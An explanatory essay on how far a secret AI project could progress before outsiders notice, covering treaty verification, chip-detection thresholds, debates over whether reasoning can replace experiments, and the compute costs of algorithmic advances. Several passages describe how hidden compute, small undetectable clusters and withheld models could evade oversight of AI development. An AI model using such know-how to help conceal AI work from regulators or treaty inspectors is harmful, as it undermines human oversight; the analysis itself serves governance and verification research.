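# Can a covert AI project advance far without visible real-world experimentation?

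## The question and the argument behind it

A covert AI project is an effort to develop artificial intelligence whose owners hide its existence, or its true purpose, from people who would want to know. A government could run one in breach of a treaty, or a company could run one in an office whose location is public. How far such a project could get before outsiders noticed is an open question in AI governance. One common answer is that it could not get far unnoticed, because very capable AI cannot be developed using computers alone. Somebody has to test its ideas in laboratories, in factories or on machines, and that work is hard to hide.

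Governments that might agree to limit AI have a stake in whether this is right, since each would give up something that a cheating partner could keep. One such proposal, the AI Futures Project's *Plan A* (July 2026), has the United States, China and others delay superintelligence (AI that outdoes people in every way) until 2040. The blogger Scott Alexander points out in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the two countries do not trust each other, so the terms have to be worth accepting even for a side that expects the other to cheat as hard as it can. This makes even small violations important. The plan's forecasters think a search would miss about 1.5% of existing chips, and Alexander cites what a cheat might do with them as one reason the deal cannot run indefinitely.

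*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Aaron Scher, 2026) uses "verification" to mean any measure that gives one party more justified confidence that another is following agreed rules. The tools for verification are far from ready. In July, Fortune (2026) reported on a letter from staff at AI companies, who wrote that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to pace frontier AI progress and asked the US government to back an international effort to build them.

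Other states may prefer threats to treaties. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, by the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold (2025), examines a scheme called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, under which a state that seeks dominance through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. The threat only works if rivals can detect the attempt. If they miss it, the other state achieves dominance first. If they wrongly believe they have detected one, they may attack a data centre that was serving ordinary customers. In Arnold's example, the United States sees China stockpiling high-end chips and concludes that it is surging ahead, when China is only preparing a national cloud computing service. Treaty partners can ask questions and send inspectors, but a state that relies on sabotage has to choose between waiting for better information and striking. Arnold thinks uncertainty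 about what a rival has and what it fears pushes both sides towards striking early.

The public has no satellites or spies to help it detect a covert AI project. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, people outside AI companies know little about how developers build and test most advanced models, especially those that companies use internally without releasing. The essay *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* describes the worry that AI might greatly speed up AI research inside one company while everyone else carries on as before, with no say in decisions that would affect them.

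### Three premises

Written out in full, the reassuring answer is an argument with three premises.

1. Large gains need real-world experiments.
2. Such experiments leave traces, meaning anything an outsider could observe: a building, a power load, a purchase, a job advertisement, a leak.
3. Someone recognises the traces in time.

If all three premises hold, a covert project cannot get far unnoticed. For short, they are the experiment premise, the trace premise and the recognition premise, and any one can fail while the others hold. The experiment premise fails if a computer can settle every question the project needs answered, however conspicuous laboratories are. The trace premise fails if outsiders cannot see any sign of the experiments, because they are small or because similar work goes on in the same building every day. The recognition premise fails if people see a trace but mistake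 it for something else, or work out what it meant too late.

Tom Reed's *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) forcefully defends the experiment premise. He argues that AI systems get good at what they can practise, and that for most tasks outside programming, the practice material does not exist until somebody puts the system to work in the economy. In his view, a data centre full of brilliant AI researchers, cut off from the world, would raise its own test scores without becoming much better at anything else. Reed contrasts this with a view he considers close to the industry default, that once AI can do the work of AI researchers and engineers (automated AI research), superhuman ability in everything else follows within a year or so, almost entirely inside data centres, and takes the rest of the world by surprise. He acknowledges that much of his case is guesswork.

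Defenders of the opposing view can accept that experiments are useful. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, grants that waiting for results would slow down a very fast thinker. But it argues that a civilisation of such thinkers would notice the delay and work to shorten it. It adds that they could sometimes skip the tests by building a device that works whichever of their ten best guesses is true. The dispute is therefore partly about whether experiments are needed at all and partly about how many. The number may matter more for secrecy, since five experiments would probably be easier to hide than fifty thousand.

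People who doubt that a project could stay secret usually have reasons beyond the need for laboratories. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* lists several. Training a powerful model might require contact with many customers, which is a version of the experiment premise. The computing and electricity would also be hard to hide, a large staff would leak, investors want to see a product, and foreign intelligence services would probably find out. The essay calls all of these reasons reasonable but none decisive, and it rates a secret burst of progress as somewhat unlikely but plausible.

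That list shows something the three-premise argument can obscure, which is that even a project that can advance far without physical experiments still needs chips, power and, for now, people, and each of those can leave traces. If the experiment premise is false, watchers lose one source of warning and have to rely more on the others. Scher regards data centres and chips as the only inputs to AI research with a notable physical footprint.

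How early a covert project must be detected depends on who needs to know about it. A state that relies on deterrence has to learn of a rival's project while sabotage could still stop it, and Arnold warns that AI may advance in spurts too quick for spies and analysts to follow. Treaty partners need to detect a violation before the violator benefits from it. The public needs to know by the time the important decisions are made, which could be well before anything visible happens.

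### What "far" can mean

A covert project could get far in any of three senses, and it is easy to slide from one to another without noticing.

An AI project could produce three kinds of results. The first is skill at work done on computers, such as writing software, proving theorems, finding security flaws and doing AI research. Its output is text or code, which its owner can use immediately. The second is sound designs for physical things, such as a molecule, an alloy or a walking robot that would work if built. The third is physical things that work, such as a drug that cures patients or a robot that crosses the room.

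A project can have a sound design without knowing that it is sound. For example, it might have a hundred candidate molecules, four of which would work, without knowing which four. Finding those four usually requires making some of the candidates.

The experiment premise is almost true by definition for working physical products, because nobody can be sure that a drug cures patients before patients have taken it. That doesn't mean it holds for designs, let alone for work done on computers. No AI can cure a disease without clinical trials, but we can't infer from this whether a hidden project could learn to break into computer networks.

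Reed doubts that an isolated data centre of geniuses could cure Alzheimer's disease, design mosquito-sized killer drones or manage a Fortune 500 company. The cure has to be a physical thing that works, while Reed describes the drone task only as producing a design. Managing a company is mostly reading, writing and talking, which a computer can do, but the only real test of a manager's decisions is how customers, staff and competitors respond. A computer can therefore check its own results on some tasks done on computers but not on others.

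### What counts as a real-world experiment

Real-world experimentation here means any test whose result comes from outside the computer, such as from a cell culture, a furnace, a robot arm or a paying customer. Physical validation is the subset that tests a design or prediction on real matter, organisms or machines. Reed's argument covers more than physical validation, because much of what he thinks AI lacks is other people's reactions, which a company can collect through a website without owning a laboratory.

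Other experiments run entirely on computers. A researcher might train one small model the old way and another a new way, then compare their scores. Or a program might write a thousand pieces of code and run each against a set of checks. The chips and the electricity they use can be detected, but they look much the same whether the machines are testing a new training method or answering customers' questions, so an outsider who finds the building still has to learn what goes on in it.

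Simulation also counts as computer work. A simulated robot falls over according to equations that somebody wrote down, so the result is only as good as the equations. A covert project can also learn from the enormous number of experiments that other people have already run and published. Those experiments left traces in the real world, but the traces point to the people who ran them.

### Who might be hiding something

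Scher asks how governments could check on AI research and considers three kinds of violators, who differ in what they have to hide.

A state that breaks an agreement may have highly competent security services and secret data centres, and the other parties may not know that its project exists. Scher compares this to a secret Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. The people checking on the state have to establish whether it has a secret project, and where.

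When an AI company does not disclose what it is doing, outsiders still know that it builds AI and roughly where its data centres are. It can hide how good its best system has become and what it uses that system for. Scher expects established developers to be generally law-abiding, but outside any agreement a company may break no law by keeping quiet. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* suggests that a company might do so to keep foreign states from stealing the system, to avoid giving competitors a reason to speed up, and to avoid a public panic that might lead the government to shut it down or take it over. The need for funding is a reason to be open, because a famous product makes it easier to raise billions, but a company could sell weaker models while keeping the strongest for itself. Outsiders can see plenty of traces of such a company's work, but they have difficulty knowing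 what the traces mean.

A small group, such as academics who continue banned research out of conviction, has few resources and little activity to hide. Scher thinks that if such groups made any progress, it would come either slowly, with many people contributing, or through a wholly new approach to AI. Their experiments might leave almost no visible signs. How dangerous that is depends on how much they could do with a few machines.

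### Training, compute and the unit for counting it

Today's leading AI models are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections, each with an adjustable strength called a weight. Developers train a network by showing it examples and slightly adjusting the weights whenever it gets something wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides the work into overlapping stages. Developers first gather and clean the data. In pre-training, the model then processes billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training refines the result, partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards good attempts. Developers then build the surrounding software, release the model to users or only within the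 company, and update it later.

Post-training bears on the experiment premise because a model's answers must be scored to produce rewards. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the answers, so a model can practise indefinitely without involving anyone outside the project. For other tasks, the rewards have to come from human judges or real-world results. The same report finds that since early 2025 improvements have increasingly come from post-training and from letting models compute for longer while they answer, rather than from making the models bigger.

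All of this uses compute, the computing capacity that developers need to train, test and run models. The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, in it. The research group Epoch AI counts a multiplication followed by an addition as two FLOP. By 2025 the largest runs had probably passed 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. A single Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of a few years ago, can perform roughly 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> low-precision operations a second at its theoretical best, so a run of that size would take one chip about 1,600 years. A hundred thousand chips would take six days, or several weeks at the speeds developers get in practice.

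Algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in method, reduces the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. GPT-5, for example, probably took less compute to train than OpenAI's earlier GPT-4.5 and outscores it on a range of tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance has been falling by a factor of two to six each year. If it fell by a factor of three each year, a training run that occupies 10,000 chips today would occupy about 1,100 in two years. A hidden project of fixed size could therefore do more each year if it found the new methods itself or learned of them from others.

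Chips differ greatly in power, so analysts measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents instead of counting chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's figure, then multiplies by the number of chips. 8-bit is a compact number format widely used for both training and running models. One million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, equal about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI chose the H100 because it was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. The measure relies on manufacturers' specifications, which can differ from real performance.

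Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI puts their combined capacity at 2 million H100-equivalents. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that outsiders could mostly expect to detect a hidden facility with roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if its owners made no active effort to conceal it. That threshold is 0.5% of the capacity Broadcom shipped that quarter.

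## Can reasoning and simulation replace experiments?

A covert project would need few visible experiments if its AI could predict the results without running them. Writers on AI have long disagreed about whether this is possible, and two essays from 2008 still represent the opposite extremes.

### How much a reasoner can get from little data

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008) is a short story that makes an argument. On an Earth where the average IQ is 140, stars start to flicker in a pattern, timed so that one flicker reaches Earth each second. The signal delivers half a megabyte of data over about six weeks and then stops, and another batch arrives ten years later. Physicists come to think that each batch is a picture of a universe with different physics. The third picture leads them to make a major correction to their theory, the fourth changes little, and the fifth looks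 almost exactly as they expected.

Yudkowsky argues that people, including Einstein, learn very little from the data they have. He writes that a superintelligence watching an apple fall on a webcam would be seriously considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though it might still think Newton's older theory more likely.

Yudkowsky has two main reasons. One is that the laws of physics are fairly simple, and mathematicians have often developed the tools to describe them in advance. Bernhard Riemann, for example, worked out the geometry of curved spaces decades before Einstein needed it. The other is that, in theory, it is possible to learn a great deal from very little data. A single bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question, can on average eliminate at most half of the probability spread over the remaining hypotheses. Twenty ideal bits could therefore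 pick one hypothesis out of a million, and a webcam frame contains far more than twenty. Yudkowsky's standard for ideal learning is Solomonoff induction, a method that considers every hypothesis a computer program could express, favours the shorter programs and updates on each observation. Nobody can run it, because it would take infinite computing power, but he uses it to show how far human science is from the theoretical limit.

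In *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), titotal, a blogger with a doctorate in computational physics, takes the apple literally. Newton's theory holds that all masses attract each other, but the pull between two apples falling side by side is too weak to move them visibly together, so their fall looks like evidence against the theory. If they weigh 100 grams each and are half a metre apart, the pull is under three trillionths of a newton, and a gentle breeze pushes each apple billions of times harder.

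Other explanations fit the video better. The ground might exert a constant force on everything, or the camera might be on an accelerating spaceship, whereas Newton's explanation requires a gigantic unseen mass somewhere below the picture. To measure the attraction between ordinary objects, Henry Cavendish had to build special equipment in the 1790s, including a 160-kilogram ball and a cage to keep out draughts. titotal then reveals that the post's pictures of an apple and some grass are computer graphics, made with software that contained neither theory of gravity.

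Yudkowsky's defenders can answer that he claimed only that general relativity would be among the hypotheses considered, and that its equations would fit in less than a kilobyte. titotal anticipates this defence, arguing that a monkey at a typewriter could also produce the equations, but they are useless until the data favour them over their rivals. More footage of the same apple would hardly help, because after 2,000 frames another one adds almost nothing.

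Yudkowsky accepts the principle behind this objection. He writes that a repetitive message carries no more information than a compressed copy of it, and that a bit carries no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with. titotal accepts that an AI could have worked out the laws of physics from the historical experiments much faster than people did, and that no real AI would have as little information as the one with the webcam. The remaining dispute is over how much a covert project could learn about the things it wants to know from existing records, such as published experiments.

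Even the people in Yudkowsky's story don't rely on reasoning alone. They learn a great deal from the other universe's physics papers, which report experiments that its inhabitants did, and when they act, they persuade an unsuspecting stranger to do a small piece of laboratory work for them. Watchers in that universe would have had only one brief job to notice, rather than a research programme. But the story is fiction, and the job succeeds because Yudkowsky wrote it that way.

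### Experiments take their own time

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired magazine, coined the word "thinkism" for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. In *Thinkism* (2008), a post on his blog The Technium, he argues that intelligence alone can't cure cancer or extend life. Nobody could work out how a cell ages by reading every paper on the subject, because the necessary experiments haven't been done. Those experiments will take days, months or years, since thinking can't speed up a cell's metabolism. Simulations run faster than life, but somebody still has to check them against real processes, which take their usual time. Kelly adds that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new without a particle collider.

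That last claim is too strong, since people do find new things in old data. Kelly also scoffed at a scenario in which an AI solves protein folding within hours. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has since made predicting a protein's shape a routine calculation. But AlphaFold learned from well over 100,000 protein structures that laboratories had measured over half a century, so Kelly was right about the need for data even though he underrated what a computer could do with it. He agrees that AI will speed up science and was mainly arguing against the idea that everything would change overnight. His argument has little bearing on what a project could achieve in five years of hidden work.

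In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, tries to estimate the speed-up. He starts from an idea in economics. An air force with too few planes gains little from more pilots, and research may likewise gain little from more intelligence if it is short of something else. He lists five possible limits. Cells, animals and machines work at their own speed, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Data may be missing. Some systems are so chaotic that even a very capable AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than people can. Human laws and habits get in the way, and the laws of physics make some things impossible.

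Even so, Amodei guesses that AI could make the most important discoveries in biology come at least ten times as fast, which would deliver 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He points out that a small number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, and that many of the discoveries could have been made years earlier. Biologists knew in the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind the gene-editing tool CRISPR, but took another 25 years to realise they could edit genes with it. He is very sceptical that AI could deliver a century's progress in one year, because researchers must repeat some experiments and redesign some equipment an "irreducible" number of times to learn what they cannot deduce.

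The evidence for a tenfold speed-up is weak, since the same people may keep succeeding partly because success brings them money, staff and good laboratories. Such a speed-up would also not make biology easier to hide, because Amodei expects AI to direct laboratory robots and human technicians, with many experiments running at once. If AI did a century of biology in ten years and needed half as many experiments per discovery, laboratories would still do five times as many experiments a year as they do now. A covert project that needed only one particular result would be much less conspicuous. Amodei also expects intelligence to find ways around its limits over time, for example by learning from cells in a dish what once required live animals, so the traces could shrink as the AI improves.

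Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect slower change. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk based on their 2025 paper of the same name, Narayanan distinguishes three stages: inventing a method, such as the language model; building products on it; and the long process of people adopting those products and changing how they work. Each stage has its own speed limits, and he expects the effects to unfold over decades. He also sees a big gap between models and products, because testing a model does not show whether a product built on it is useful. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, which he wrote with Kapoor, argues that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. The two think this would hold even if AI began improving itself, because many limits on its power are outside the system.

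*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that AI could differ from earlier technologies even if its effects arrive gradually at first. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument has a more direct problem when applied to a covert project, because many of the limits they describe apply to a technology spreading through society. A government that wants to break into a rival's networks needs only one working system and one user, and it doesn't have to win customers or satisfy a regulator. It would still face the gap between good test scores and reliability, since a system that passes every in-house test may fail on the rival's network.

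### What reasoning can save and what somebody has to measure

Reasoning can reduce the number of experiments needed by getting more out of existing data, calculating results where the theory is known, choosing better experiments and preventing some failed attempts. Part of the disagreement comes from treating these four ways as a single substitute for experiments.

In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for small differences in the travel time of light that should have appeared if the Earth was moving through the ether, a substance that physicists believed carried light. They found none. As Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* recounts, many physicists kept the ether anyway, and Hendrik Lorentz proposed that objects moving through it became shorter. Einstein published special relativity, which didn't need the ether, in 1905. A better reasoner might have saved most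 of those 18 years without doing a new experiment.

Calculation can replace a measurement when physicists know the governing equations, but the calculation may be too large to carry out. In titotal's field, computational physics, a single equation in principle describes how the electrons in a crystal behave. One sodium atom and one chlorine atom, the ingredients of table salt, have 28 electrons between them. Writing down the exact state of those electrons on a coarse grid, with ten points in each direction, would take 10<sup>84</sup> numbers, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

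Physicists therefore use approximations. The computing time for one common kind grows with the cube of the number of electrons, so if 100 electrons take a minute, 10,000 take about two years. For a more accurate method, the time grows with the fourth power, and the results can still be several per cent off. AI can speed up such calculations and may find better approximations, but nobody knows how much better the approximations can get.

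Kohli (2026) regards many of the hardest scientific problems as problems of search and reasoning. Choosing an experiment is one of them. *Designing physics experiments with artificial intelligence* (*Nature*, 2026) explores how AI can search a vast range of hardware configurations and propose new layouts. A well-chosen experiment can replace several others, though someone still has to build the apparatus.

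Avoiding failures can greatly reduce the number of designs a project has to make and test. Suppose 1% of its candidate designs would work. It would have to test about 300 of them for a 95% chance of finding at least one that does. If better predictions raised the success rate to 20%, it would need to test only 14. This may be the most useful of the four savings for a project trying to stay hidden.

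None of these savings supplies a fact that nobody has measured and that existing data don't determine. Even with the exact equation and unlimited computing, a physicist couldn't calculate the precise electrical properties of a particular block of silicon without knowing what impurities it contains. This is an everyday example of Yudkowsky's point about missing correlations. Often the existing data will narrow down the answer without settling it, and a covert project must then either run the experiment or gamble on its best guess.

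### Nuclear weapons without test explosions

The United States carried out 1,054 nuclear tests between 1945 and 1992 and then stopped. Over the next three decades, its weapons laboratories kept the existing warheads in service with the help of some of the world's most powerful computers. People who think simulation can replace experiments can fairly cite this as a case where it replaced highly visible ones.

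The simulations relied on the earlier explosions. Scientists could simulate an old test, compare the result with the records and correct the program where the two differed. They also needed new measurements, because the old tests could not show how warheads would age over decades in storage. The government paid for large experimental facilities to provide this data. One of them, the National Ignition Facility in California, fires lasers at tiny fuel capsules in a building the size of three football pitches. Simulations had led its scientists to expect ignition, a fusion reaction that releases more energy than the lasers deliver to the target, by 2012. They achieved it in December 2022.

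Simulation was therefore most trustworthy for designs close to those that people had already tested. A state with a large archive of test data can do a lot without a visible explosion, but buying the same computers would not give a state without such an archive the same confidence. An archive is not always essential, though. The United States used the Hiroshima bomb without first testing its design in an explosion, because the designers trusted their calculations and laboratory measurements. They were less confident in the Nagasaki design, so they tested it in New Mexico first. How much testing a project needs depends on both how well its designers can calculate and how much error the design can tolerate.

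### The 1911 test

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a test of how much an AI can derive from existing knowledge. As Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* (2026) reports, he would train a system only on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it could work out general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He would consider a system that succeeded to be artificial general intelligence, AI with the full range of human mental abilities.

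General relativity is a good test case because Einstein worked mostly from published results. Astronomers had known since 1859, for example, that Mercury's orbit drifts slightly more than Newton's theory allows. Zahavy (2026), a Google DeepMind researcher, argues in *LLMs can't jump* that Einstein had too few observations to find the theory by induction, or generalising from many examples, and that he couldn't have deduced his starting assumptions because deduction itself has to start from assumptions. Zahavy argues that Einstein needed abduction, the invention of a new explanation, and thinks the way language models are built prevents them from doing this. Yudkowsky uses the same theory to argue nearly the opposite, that a good enough mind needs very little data. They could both be right, since Zahavy is writing about current language models and Yudkowsky about a superintelligence.

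Several teams have tried versions of the test. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (Zhang Jiaxin, 2026), an article in China's Science and Technology Daily that draws on reporting by *Nature*, describes how Michael Hla trained a model on texts from before 1900 and prompted it with observations that had puzzled physicists. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to quantum theory, but it usually imitated the language of old physics books. Nick Levine and colleagues built a model that was supposed to know nothing after 1930, but it could answer some questions about the 1950s because historical collections contain wrong dates and stray modern text. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tests models for this problem with questions about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. A correct answer about an event after a model's cutoff suggests that later knowledge leaked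 into its training data.

The failures so far reveal little about what a large system could do. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, the technical description of one version of Hla's model, lists 3.29 billion parameters, or weights, and 22 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of pre-1900 text. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, its basic training took about 4 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP, less than 1/200,000 of the compute used in the largest runs of 2025. *Introducing talkie* gives 13 billion parameters and 260 billion tokens for Levine's larger model, or about 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, still thousands of times less than those runs. Anyone who wants to train a much larger model will have trouble finding enough old text.

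An experiment with invented solar systems avoids the problem of leaked history. Zhang reports that Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and his colleagues gave a model many simulated planetary systems, all of which obeyed Newton's laws. The model learned something from them, but it came up with a different, wrong law of gravity for each system instead of the single correct one. A covert project that relied on such a model could get good predictions for familiar cases but bad ones for a new design, and not find out until somebody tested the design. Mullainathan does see real conceptual progress in an AI's May 2026 refutation of an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős, because the AI introduced some small new abstractions. That makes it harder to argue that such systems can only recombine what they have read.

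An AI that passed the 1911 test would still need measurements to confirm its answer. In 1911 Einstein calculated how far the sun's gravity should bend passing starlight, and his answer was about half the correct value. His finished theory of 1915 doubled it. An AI that had derived general relativity from 1911 knowledge would have given the right number, but its owners could not have been sure of it until astronomers photographed stars near the sun during the 1919 eclipse.

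## How much computing AI research needs

AI researchers run many experiments, but they run them on computer chips. They can't reliably tell by reasoning alone whether a new training method will work, so they train a model with it and measure the result. The usual measure is the loss, which is how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen before. No one outside the data centre has to take part. A covert project therefore mostly has to hide its chips, and the number it needs depends on how much trial and error an advance takes.

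### From an idea to a full training run

Suppose a researcher thinks of a new way to adjust a network's weights, and a small model trained with it overnight beats one trained the old way. Colleagues then repeat the comparison with models ten times larger, then a hundred times larger, because many ideas that help small models do nothing for big ones. Ideas that still help at the larger sizes go into the recipe for the next full training run, which costs too much to repeat if the recipe is wrong.

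Researchers also use the smaller runs to predict how the full one will go. They train models of several sizes, draw a curve through the losses, known as a scaling law, and extend it. Meta used about 6.6 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP on these runs before training its largest Llama 3 model. The full run took 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, almost 600 times as much. Anthropic has a team for this work, and Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence* describes the team's purpose as reducing uncertainty before the company uses the compute.

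Most successful ideas help only a little. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* quotes Amodei as saying that leading companies regularly find changes that help as much as having about 1.2 times the compute, sometimes twice the compute, and occasionally ten times.

Published figures for training compute usually leave out experiments. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. DeepSeek needed 2.8 million GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour), or about eight weeks on the 2,048 chips it reported using. Meta needed 30.8 million on better chips for a model that performed no better. Some people doubt DeepSeek's figure, which also excludes earlier research and trial runs. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that only a minority of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into the final training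 of models it released. A covert project that planned only for the final run could therefore be badly short of chips.

### What 36 innovations cost

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated how much compute it took to develop 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, he added up the compute used in the experiments in the paper that introduced it.

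He measured both total FLOP and hardware capacity, because an innovation can need a lot of one and little of the other. For example, a new way of splitting a model across hundreds of chips gives mathematically the same result as before, so it may not need a long training run, but testing it properly requires hundreds of chips. Nine of the 36 innovations used a negligible number of FLOP.

Barnett then asked how many of these advances researchers could have made with limited computing. About half would have been possible with no more FLOP than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, its 2019 model, and about half with no more than eight H100s. Roughly a third of the innovations on his list fit under both limits. Scher regards a cluster of eight H100s as effectively undetectable because he knows of no method that could reliably find all such clusters.

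A patient group could do more than these limits suggest. Eight H100s running at 40% of their top speed in 16-bit arithmetic would perform about 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP in a year. That exceeds the reported total for 29 of the 36 innovations, although several of the 29 also need far more than eight chips at once. Even the innovation that used the most compute, a way of training models to predict several words ahead, used less than 1/250 as much as the largest training runs of 2025.

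The main weakness of these figures is that they cover only published successes and leave out failed attempts, the earlier work each paper built on, and later tests at larger scale. But researchers with plenty of chips have little reason to economise, so Barnett doesn't treat the figures as the minimum an innovation requires. He also looked only at pre-training, and developers have since shifted much of their effort to post-training.

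The compute used per innovation is also growing, and rose about 2.5-fold a year among innovations that used a meaningful amount. If the trends continue, a typical innovation in 2028 will require 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. That is only a tenth of the detection threshold estimated in *How to Catch a GPU*.

### Advances that pay off only at scale

An earlier study estimated that better algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues looked for the sources of this gain in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They undid the improvements in a small modern language model one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss.

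Most of the changes gave less than a twofold gain. The gains also overlapped, so multiplying them predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over an older design, when the actual improvement was 7.9-fold. Gundlach and colleagues then added other researchers' estimates for changes they hadn't tested themselves, but could still explain less than a 100-fold gain at small scale.

The team found most of the remaining gain by looking at larger scales. From 2017 the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, replaced the LSTM, an older design that reads text one piece at a time. The team trained both at several sizes and found that the transformer needed about 8 times less compute to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extending the curves to the amounts of compute used in 2023 gives an advantage of about 350 times. The Chinchilla scaling law of 2022, which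 showed that developers should increase training data in step with model size, added a further factor of 3.7. Together these two changes account for 88% of the gain the team could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale because the gains multiply.

The 350 figure is an extrapolation from models with fewer than 30 million parameters, and a modest error in a curve's slope would change it considerably. But the general finding fits what practitioners told Scher's sources, that many ideas work in small experiments and then scale poorly. Chinchilla corrected an earlier scaling law that was wrong partly because its experiments were too small. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some algorithms might even make small models worse and large ones better, and a covert project with few chips would discard those algorithms.

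Both of the big advances are on Barnett's list. The experiments in the original transformer paper took 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, and all its models were trained on a single machine with eight chips. Chinchilla took about 2,600 times as much compute. A small hidden group could therefore have discovered the transformer but would have struggled to discover Chinchilla, and it couldn't have gained the full benefit of either. But it could have read about both, so published research may be worth more to a small project than its own experiments.

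Using a discovery can therefore take far more compute than making it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms raise an AI's abilities only if its developer has enough training compute to exploit them. In that case, even a large improvement in algorithms would do little for a project until it acquired more chips. The real situation is probably less extreme, but the usual estimates of algorithmic progress are based largely on increasingly large models, so they are likely to overstate what a small project would gain each year.

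### Can researchers make up for missing chips?

A covert project short of chips might still have plenty of researchers, especially if they are AI systems. They could make up for some of the missing compute by designing better experiments, learning more from small ones and stopping the hopeless ones early. But if every good idea eventually needs a large training run, extra researchers will just spend their time waiting for chips.

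Economists have a standard formula for this kind of question. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson applies it to AI research:

Y = [½K<sup>ρ</sup> + ½L<sup>ρ</sup>]<sup>1/ρ</sup>

Y is the pace of progress, K is compute and L is research labour, each set to 1 at today's level. ρ measures how easily one input can replace the other. If ρ is negative, L<sup>ρ</sup> shrinks towards zero as labour grows, so with compute fixed the pace can never exceed (½)<sup>1/ρ</sup>. For ρ = −0.4, which is close to an estimate for American manufacturing, the ceiling is about six times today's pace, no matter how many researchers there are or how clever they are. For ρ = −0.2 the ceiling is 32 times today's pace, and if ρ is zero or more there is no ceiling.

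In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how easily labour replaces compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, where any value above 1 means that a fixed amount of compute puts no ceiling on what additional labour can achieve. Compute became much cheaper relative to salaries over the period, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. From this, Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which means labour and compute replace each other easily.

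They then replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run near the size of its biggest models. The result dropped to about zero, meaning that more researchers without more large experiments would add nothing. The cost of large experiments had risen faster than the cost of researchers, yet the companies hadn't shifted toward relying on researchers.

It would be a mistake to put much weight on either number.

 

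Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for most companies' research compute, so they assumed that each company always spent a third as much on research as on training. They acknowledge that this assumption holds constant the number of large experiments, one of the quantities they needed to observe.

Davidson thinks compute will hold AI research back less than capital holds back factories, and puts ρ between −0.2 and 0. The factory estimates describe what happens when a firm hires more workers, whereas AI researchers could also become smarter and faster. Better algorithms would let a company run more experiments on the same chips. He adds that the world can run fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago, because training runs have grown faster than the supply of AI chips, yet algorithmic progress hasn't slowed.

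Gundlach and colleagues' results weaken that last argument. If much of the measured progress came from using known methods at larger scale, growing budgets could have hidden a slowdown in discovery. A covert project with a fixed stock of chips could not rely on that growth.

Effective training compute counts better methods as well as more chips. Davidson gives a 10 to 40% chance that AI research could multiply it by 100,000 within a year without new hardware. He thinks a smaller burst is more likely. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance of fitting more than three years of progress into one year, and about a 20% chance of fitting in more than ten.

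These forecasts don't cover a project with only a fraction of a leading company's chips. The AI Futures Project estimated in July 2026 that having a tenth of the research and development compute would make an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly improves AI, about six times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. If a company with a million H100-equivalents needed one year to get from one level of ability to another, a project that started from the same level with 100,000 would need about six years, and probably between three and a half and eight.

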